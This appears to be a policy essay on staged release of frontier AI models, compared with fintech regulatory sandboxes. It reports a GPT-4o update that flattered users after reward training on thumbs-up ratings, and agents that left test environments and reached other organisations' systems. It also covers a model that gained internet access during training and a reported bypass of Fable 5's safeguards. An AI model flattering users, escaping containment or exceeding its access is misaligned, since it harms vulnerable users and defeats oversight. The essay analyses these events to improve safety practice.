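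The decision was reasonable, but the evidence for it was weaker than nine months of monitoring might suggest. The partners had shown that misuse was possible, and the monitoring covered mainly the people least able to carry it out. OpenAI had said in August that malicious use or a partner's findings could change its plans, but it never specified how much misuse would be too much. Comparing each version only with the one before is also risky, because a developer could take many small steps and end up with a model it would never have released in one go. OpenAI's last step added 0.19 points to the credibility score, but its last two steps together added 0.84.

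At the time, some researchers thought the staged release was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. A leak can also end a stage early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

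The developer also usually chooses the early users, who may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead, which would also make it more likely that someone would try uses the developer had not thought of.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

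OpenAI runs its chatbot, ChatGPT, on computers it controls, so it can replace the model for everyone within a day and can also restore the old one. In April 2025, it released an update to the GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, then reversed the update. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety problem as well as an irritation, because some users were emotionally dependent on the chatbot or mentally unwell.

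The update had gone through several checks, including a trial with a small number of users. The table summarises the evidence OpenAI had before the launch, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Evidence before launch | What it suggested | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results | None of them measured sycophancy |
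| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the model was "slightly" off | The doubts were subjective and mostly about tone |
| Earlier research on emotional reliance | The general risk was known | It was not yet part of the launch checks |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. A model could pass them and still flatter ordinary users.

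OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers despite a few experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was particularly misleading because OpenAI judged the update partly by its thumbs-up ratings, which it had also trained the update to earn. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI had begun using these ratings as an extra reward in training. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

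A larger trial would have led to the same mistake, made with more confidence. But if the updated model blatantly flattered people in even one in twenty conversations, a reviewer who read 100 conversations looking for flattery would almost certainly have found it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

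The trial clearly failed to catch the harm before OpenAI scaled up the update, although the company corrected it quickly. It is unclear why feedback turned against the update so soon after a favourable trial. Perhaps people enjoy a flattering answer when they rate it on its own, and notice the pattern only after several conversations or when they see other people's.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. For some updates, it also planned an extra phase in which volunteers would try the model and comment on it. Volunteers can describe problems they couldn't convey with a thumbs-up, but people who sign up to try a new chatbot may not be the people flattery harms most.

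### Distress among ChatGPT users

After the withdrawal, people still worried about what long conversations with chatbots might do to vulnerable users. A news article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which summarizes the GPT-4o case and the harms that resulted. Individual stories like these show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

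In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these rates meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

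A developer would learn very little about rates this low from a small trial. A trial with 500 users has about a 70% chance, by the detection formula, of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To find out whether a new model makes such signs more common, a developer would need even more users. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 0.07% rate would require about 34,000 users in each group, and the same chance of detecting an increase of one tenth would require more than 2.3 million in each. Only a service with a very large number of users could run such a comparison.

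Even with enough users, the rate is hard to measure because software has to pick out the relevant conversations. When real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them and make the rate look much higher than it is, as with the detector for GPT-2's writing. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its estimates significantly. Clinicians who judged the chatbot's answers in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

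The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anybody's distress. Some people in any large population are in crisis in any given week, and they may turn to a chatbot because of it. OpenAI estimated that an update to its newer model, GPT-5, had reduced unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in actual use. This figure measures how well the model responded, and finding out whether those users fared better afterwards would require following them up.

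To study rare conversations without waiting for them to occur, OpenAI also assembled more than 1,000 especially challenging mental health conversations and tested its models on them before release. The updated GPT-5 gave satisfactory answers 92% of the time by OpenAI's automated scoring, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found a smaller improvement over GPT-4o, of 39%. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, which large-scale use had shown to be worth testing for, to its standard tests, so that later models could be checked before anyone used them.

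### Claude Mythos and the first fifty partners

In April 2026 Anthropic, another AI company, restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it was withholding the model from the public because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026).

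About 50 organisations got access to the model through a scheme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. They were to use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar. The main purpose of this limited access was therefore to protect the partners' software, and through it the public, rather than to find problems with the model.

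Within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anybody can use and which volunteers often maintain. For these it published unusually complete figures:

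| Open-source vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic reported at maintainers' request without checking them first.)

About 9% of the vulnerabilities that experts checked did not exist, and the model had overstated the severity of many others. The plan itself also had a problem, because the model could find flaws much faster than people could repair them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Only 14% of the serious flaws it had reported had been patched by late May, though many of the reports were recent. If the restricted stage was meant to give defenders a head start, the number of patches is a better guide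 to when it should end than the number of flaws found.

Anthropic held back the details of unpatched flaws because publishing them would help attackers. The software industry usually waits to publish such details until 90 days after a flaw is discovered, or about 45 days after it is patched. Protecting users from attackers is a better reason for secrecy than sparing a company embarrassment, but the secrecy meant that outsiders could not check most of the partners' results at the time. The update also does not mention whether any partner misused the model or lost control of it.

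On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose failure would do the most damage. For most, it estimated that a major attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

### Public release, and a withdrawal three days later

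Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said wider access would depend on building strong enough safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet done so and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough.

The likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for crude safeguards. On 2 June it had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but those on Fable 5 were strong and imprecise. Separate AI systems detected requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model, even though many were harmless. Anthropic reported that they did this in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

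Anthropic had given the partners Mythos for exactly the work that Fable's safeguards block, so their experience could not show whether those safeguards worked. That evidence had to come from people Anthropic asked to attack the safeguards. Participants in a public bounty scheme found no general way to defeat them in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made some progress towards one in a short trial.

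On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Officials had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and produced nothing that other public models could not. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases.

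The government first let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed off, Constantin (2026) reported on 27 June in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government trusted its users. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also made the model refuse more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

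It is hard to say how serious this fault was. Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in minimising it, and the government did not explain its concern in its letter. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions anyone harmed by the fault. But outsiders found a gap that thousands of hours of testing had missed, and Anthropic closed it. Anthropic could do this only because the model ran on its own or its partners' computers, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

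### Vetted access becomes routine

In August 2026 Anthropic widened access again by building Mythos 5 into a product that searches companies' code for vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. Customers can benefit from what the model finds without being able to experiment with the whole model, which makes the product a useful step between limiting the model to a closed group and releasing it to the public.

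By November, organisations could apply for access. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, and offers both groups its newest restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets a version called Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Sophos, a security company that defends more than 625,000 organisations, joined in June and also belongs to Project Glasswing. It uses OpenAI's models to investigate threats and fix weaknesses, with its own analysts overseeing the work.

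Vetting contains harm by keeping dangerous people out, but it also makes the early stage a poor test of misuse. If 200 security companies use a model responsibly for six months, the developer has good evidence of how security companies behave but almost no evidence of what a criminal gang would do with the same model. Vetted users can reveal what a model can do, how often it errs and whether defenders can keep up, but to learn how easily it can be misused, a developer has to hire people to try.

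The developer must also be able to see what approved users are doing. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos model use for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. Some approved security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep that agreement for now. This protects confidential code, but it leaves Anthropic with fewer records to examine for users who face fewer safeguards than the public does.

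Google also opened a leading model to selected users first. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while access was still restricted (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). In Anthropic's own comparison, Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on a test of business tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%. These scores measure ability, so to judge Carbon's restricted stage as a safety measure, outsiders would need to know whom Google selected and why, what problems those users reported, and what Google required before letting in more people.

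Restricted access also loses its value once competitors catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Its partners therefore had limited time to fix their software, however carefully Anthropic controlled its own model.

### Harm before anyone has access

All these stages limit who can use a model. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Meta reported a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The models were still under evaluation, so a cap on customers would not have protected the organisations affected.

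OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, already covered part of this problem. It requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But a company may have to test a model to learn which level it has reached, and these incidents happened during tests.

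OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, which eWeek reports would add about 20% to the computing needed for development. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company now runs its most advanced training without a live internet connection and has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

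The company has also made use by its own staff a formal stage between research and release, with one review before staff can use a model and another before it is released. For these decisions it has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough. Employees could be good early testers because they know the technology and can report faults to the people able to fix them. But they may give a model access to valuable code and internal systems, so a few employees could expose the company and others to more danger than a much larger number of people chatting with the same model.

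## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

A developer that releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) in stages relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The early stage limits the damage.
2. It reveals the harms that matter.
3. Somebody who can stop the expansion sees the evidence.
4. The developer scales up the same thing it tested.
5. The developer can reverse the expansion.

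If all five are true, staged release should catch harms before they spread. A stage can still be useful if only some are true, because a cap on users limits damage by itself, and a developer that can withdraw a model quickly can tolerate missing more harms in testing. But a stage catches a harm only if somebody with the power to act learns of it, and the finding still applies to the version that everyone gets.

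### Limiting the damage

In finance, caps on the number of customers and the amount of money in a test limited how much could be lost, because most of the possible losses fell on the firm's own customers.

Testing with a small group limits harm to users about as well in AI as in fintech, but it is less effective in AI at limiting harm to other people. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice during a test with 500 users, at most 500 people receive it. But if one of those users uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims are patients who may never have heard of the model. The number of users is a poor guide to the possible damage in such cases, so the developer must also choose the users carefully and limit what the model will do for them.

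Many companies also build products on the same model. A developer might limit its own app to 10,000 people while a bank's chatbot and a recruiter's software pass on the same model's errors to millions. The British regulator has warned about depending too heavily on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). A useful cap would count use across every product, much as the aggregate caps in Britain's Digital Securities Sandbox cover all firms together. A developer can count total use of a hosted model, because every request reaches computers that it or its cloud partners run, but it can't count the users of a rival's model with the same weakness.

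### Revealing the harms that matter

Small financial tests were good at revealing faults that were common, quick and visible, and they often missed the rest.

AI developers are much better placed than fintech firms to find rare harms that appear quickly. If 60,000 people use a model for a week and careful reviewers find no case of a particular harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 user in 20,000. The same result in a fintech test with 500 customers gives an upper bound of about 1 in 170. Developers can also log conversations, so reviewers can find problems that nobody complained about and search old records for problems they have only just thought of.

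The logs don't record what people do after they close the app, such as whether they followed the advice or stopped seeing their friends. Adding users also doesn't make slow harms appear sooner.

Misuse is harder to measure because the rule of three only works if the rate is fixed, and misusers adapt. Suppose testers try 10,000 times to get hacking instructions from a model and fail every time. The rule puts the upper bound on their success rate at 0.03%. Then somebody finds a wording that works and posts it online, and almost every later attempt succeeds. Criminals adapt to payments apps too, but fraud is only one of the risks of those apps. Misuse is the main risk of a model that a developer withholds because it is so good at hacking.

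### Who sees the evidence

In the FCA's sandbox, the regulator sees the test results and must approve wider permission before the firm can grow.

Frontier AI is in a worse position than fintech because the developer usually collects the evidence, judges it and decides whether to expand. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, although some of its expert testers had doubts. Voluntary outside review may not fix this, since a company can leave when the review becomes inconvenient, as Upstart did. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but only after the public launch.

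*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the British government proposed in October for a cyber security bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such inspections would help staged release most if inspectors saw the results of each stage before the next stage began and had the power to delay it.

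### Scaling up what was tested

Financial products and the service around them often changed after testing, such as when a call centre replaced the founder who used to phone every late payer.

An AI developer is better placed in principle, because it can serve an identical copy of a model to 500 people or 500 million. In practice, developers update their models often, and the model is only part of what people use. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* define an AI system to include the setting in which a firm uses the model, human oversight, and controls on inputs and outputs. By that definition, a developer changes the system whenever it loosens a filter or connects the model to users' email. Anthropic's Mythos partners and the public therefore used different systems, even when the underlying model was the same.

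### Going back

Exit plans made small financial tests easy to close, but customers of Tokenize Xchange could not get their money back once the company had grown.

The developer of a hosted model is better placed than most financial firms to reverse a release. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a lender can't undo a loan that has already ruined someone's credit record. But withdrawing a model doesn't repair the harm it has done, and withdrawal becomes more disruptive as people depend more on the model for their work.

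A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has let people download the weights (the model's parameters), as was the case with GPT-2. Anyone with a copy can also try to remove the model's safeguards. The developer should therefore decide separately whether to publish the weights, after the stages of release that it can still reverse.

### Objections to staging

Governments built sandboxes largely to promote innovation, so they are arguably a poor test of staging for safety. The FCA never set a target for finding unsuspected harms, so the small number of documented catches doesn't show that a test designed to find them would fail. Sandboxes don't prove that staging works, either. The statistics of small tests still carry over to frontier AI, because they don't depend on whether the designers wanted growth or safety. The conflict of interest also carries over, since a developer with a launch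 date has at least as much reason to want a good result as a regulator that hopes to attract start-ups.

Another objection is that restricted access favours large companies. Financial sandboxes mostly attracted small ones. In 2025, 87% of the firms applying to the FCA's sandbox and its advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos included large companies such as Apple. There was good reason to include them, because a flaw in Apple's software exposes far more people than a flaw in a start-up's. But the partners also learn to use a powerful model months before their competitors can. A developer could reduce this advantage by publishing its selection criteria and reserving places for small firms and volunteer programmers. It should also recruit some testers who have no commercial use for the model, since a partner that profits from early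 access has little reason to recommend delay.

The hardest objection to answer is that delay achieves little if rivals soon catch up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A restricted model's lead could be somewhat longer than Raschka's figure, because he compared only models the public can use. Even so, a developer that withholds a model may gain only a few months before anyone can download a similar one.

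But defenders can use those months to make repairs. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers can patch 100 a month. After three months, 700 flaws remain unpatched, and after seven months, 300. If the developer pays for enough extra programmers to patch 250 a month, only 250 flaws remain after three months, so faster repair can help more than a longer delay.

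Governments can also pay for repairs. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Another £60 million will go to a "National Cyber Shield", which includes early work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend networks.

This reply is strongest for hacking. The same package includes £65 million to monitor biological threats and develop medical countermeasures, but a new vaccine or drug usually takes years, so a lead of a few months gives less protection against a biological attack. If the harm is flattery or emotional reliance, outsiders have little to repair, and a delay helps only if the developer uses it to study the problem.

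### Sandboxes for AI

Governments and regulators are now applying sandboxes to AI. The table shows what five schemes do, or would do, about measuring harm, checking the firm's work and publishing results.

| Scheme | Measures of harm | Who checks, besides the firm | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national AI sandboxes | Left to each agreed test plan | National authority | Annual reports or summaries |
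| US SANDBOX Act (a bill) | List of foreseeable risks | Federal agencies | That a firm is in the sandbox |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Unclear | Regulators | Unclear |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Risks and metrics chosen before live monitoring | FCA and an outside specialist | Evaluation of the pilot |
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | None, but firms state intended benefits | Mentors advise | Presentations at a showcase |

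The EU's AI sandbox scheme is late. An amending law moved the deadline for national sandboxes back a year, to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing research for the European Parliament, reports that in August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running and sixteen countries had announced no plans for one. Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems.

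On paper, the EU sandboxes have better reporting duties than the FCA's original one. Under Article 57 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the authority supervises each test to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can suspend the test if the firm can't reduce them. The authority must write an exit report for each firm but can publish it only if the firm agrees. It must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons learned. The Act allows authorities to involve outsiders but does not require independent testers.

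These national sandboxes mainly suit products such as recruitment software. A frontier developer might fit better in an EU-level sandbox, which the European Commission's AI Office may now create. It could cover systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. But small and medium-sized companies would have priority, as Lewis Silkin notes, so the largest developers could be admitted last.

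US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let AI developers apply for waivers of federal rules through a scheme run by the White House science office, according to Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that applicants would have to list foreseeable risks, explain how they would reduce them and, once accepted, report any harm within 72 hours. Each waiver would last up to two years, and a firm could renew it for up to ten years in all.

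Congress would also receive regular reports, according to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The tracker wtfvote.us listed no further action by late May 2026.

AI companies in a sandbox would be exempt from any rules the government waived, though Cruz said a sandbox "is not a free pass" because they would still have to obey the same laws as everyone else (Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025)). A ten-year waiver is hard to call a test, and it may be difficult to end. Skerry warns that when an exemption runs out, the regulator must enforce the rule, shut the firm down or make the exemption permanent. The bigger weakness for staged release is that the scheme would not constrain a developer that can launch its model without a waiver.

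Britain's AI Growth Lab has moved a little further. Bird & Bird's *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes* describes the original proposal, in which the government promised strict supervision and a halt to testing if "unacceptable risks" emerged. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government intended to introduce legislation (Westminster Brief). The government announced the Lab in June, with the Ministry of Justice leading a first rollout in legal services, according to the law firm Howard Kennedy. The promise to halt a test will be stronger if the Lab defines an unacceptable risk before the test starts. For legal services, it could use Utah's definitions of harm and audit a sample of the work.

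The FCA's AI Live Testing comes closest to a test designed to find harm. It begins with a discussion of the system's main risks, including any effects on the wider financial system. The FCA and Advai, an AI testing company, then review how the firm plans to test and monitor the system. The firm runs the test and measures the system against the identified risks and metrics, and all three assess the results together. A test normally lasts about six months, but its length depends on when there is enough data to judge the system, which is a better rule than a fixed end date.

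The scheme has limits as a safeguard. The FCA describes it as exploratory, and it does not audit or certify anything. Advai is independent of the firms but works under confidentiality agreements, so it can't publish what it finds. A firm must discuss any material change in how it uses the AI, and the FCA can end its participation at any time. But the FCA expects participants to already hold the permissions they need, so removing a bank from the scheme would not by itself stop the bank from using the system. The FCA would have to use its ordinary powers to do that. Applicants must also show that their project could contribute to economic growth.

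In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from AI Live Testing (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)). They cover the treatment of vulnerable customers, accountability and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Such examples can help firms that never took part in the testing. The evaluation that the FCA plans to publish would be even more useful if it gave error rates and the number of customers in each test.

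The Supercharged Sandbox takes products at an earlier stage of development and has no live customers. The FCA accepted 21 of 199 applicants for the current round, which runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*. Those accepted get computing power, synthetic and curated data, and access to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic supplies Claude as a tool, so the scheme does not test whether Claude itself is safe to release. The participants presented their work at a showcase in November, but firms showing their products to an industry audience have little reason to dwell on failures.

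AI Live Testing could still reveal flaws in frontier models. If three banks built products on the same model and all found the same error, the FCA could trace it to the model's supplier. A single bank wouldn't have enough information to do that.

### A release plan for one model

Suppose a developer has a new hosted model that can hold long conversations, carry out tasks on a user's computer and find software flaws better than any public model. The numbers in this plan are invented. Before anyone outside the company uses the model, the developer names the harms it will look for:

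| Harm | How to count it | Condition for expanding |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a user's bad idea | Reviewers compare conversations with the new and old models, without knowing which is which | No statistically significant increase |
| Serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting a user's files | Searches of task records, checked by people, and user reports | Upper bound of 1 user in 20,000 |
| Help with a cyberattack | Outside testers try to defeat the safeguards, and staff trace reported attacks | No known method that others could copy |
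| Emotional reliance | Surveys of people using the new and old models after three and twelve months | No statistically significant increase |

It then sets the size and length of each stage:

| Stage | Who has access | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside testers, on computers with no internet connection | 1 month |
| 2 | 200 security teams, including 50 from small firms or volunteer projects | 2 months |
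| 3 | 60,000 ordinary users | 1 month |
| 4 | 2 million ordinary users | 2 months |
| 5 | Everyone, except 60,000 users who keep the old model | No end date |

The security teams get the model without its cybersecurity safeguards so that they can find and repair flaws. Their stage ends when programmers have patched 80% of the serious flaws the teams report. It ends after six months at the latest, because by then attackers may be able to download a similar model.

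The developer picks the 60,000 ordinary users at random, because volunteers may not be typical. It tells them the model is new, lets them switch back, and counts how many do. If reviewers find no serious unauthorised action among these users, the model meets the condition for expanding. If they find one, the developer must fix the cause and repeat the stage.

Suppose the old model makes bad endorsements in 2% of conversations. Reviewers would need about 3,800 conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 3% in the new model, based on the formula for comparing two rates. At three minutes per conversation, ten reviewers could read all 7,600 in a working week.

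The stage with 2 million users is for catching rarer harms. If the model seriously harms 1 user in 100,000, there is a 55% chance that a group of 60,000 has no cases, but a group of 2 million should have about 20. A model with that many users is also a more attractive target, so the developer may learn how real attackers behave. The first survey on emotional reliance takes place as this stage ends, three months after the first ordinary users got access. If the harm takes six months on average to appear, and the delays follow the exponential pattern used earlier for slow harms, that survey could detect about 39% of the eventual cases. The twelve-month survey could detect about 86%.

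An independent board chooses three outside teams to test the model throughout. They get the exact version the public would use and one without safeguards. They can publish their findings after 90 days, without details that would help an attacker. They report to the developer and a release panel at the same time. Most of the panel's members work for neither the developer nor its partners, and the developer publicly promises not to begin a new stage without the panel's consent. A regulator with legal powers would be harder to ignore, but outsiders would at least know if the developer broke this promise.

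The stopping rule can apply even when the measurements look good. If two of the outside teams think something is wrong, they can pause the expansion for two weeks while reviewers investigate, even if they can't yet measure the problem. If anyone defeats the safeguards with a method others could copy, the developer restores the old model for ordinary users within 24 hours and keeps it there until the outside teams have checked a fix.

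After any change to the model's weights, standing instructions or safeguards, the developer must repeat the tests and try the new version with 60,000 users for at least a week. If the model gains a new power, such as spending a user's money, the outside testers must check it first. The developer compares each version with both the first and the latest versions the panel approved, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed. It can release an urgent safety fix immediately and test it afterwards.

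After full release, the 60,000 people who keep the old model serve as a comparison group for harms that develop slowly. They can switch to the new model, and the developer keeps the group for a year. Every month the developer publishes the number of confirmed cases of each harm, the number of users and the number of conversations that reviewers read. The panel can still order a return to the old model.

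The stages before full release take at least six months, a long delay when a competitor can catch up in less time. Few developers would accept that for a routine update, and an update that adds no dangerous ability could reasonably start with the 60,000 ordinary users. The developer keeps the weights private throughout. If it later wants to publish them, it should first let the outside teams modify a copy as freely as the public could, because the panel could not recall the model after publication.
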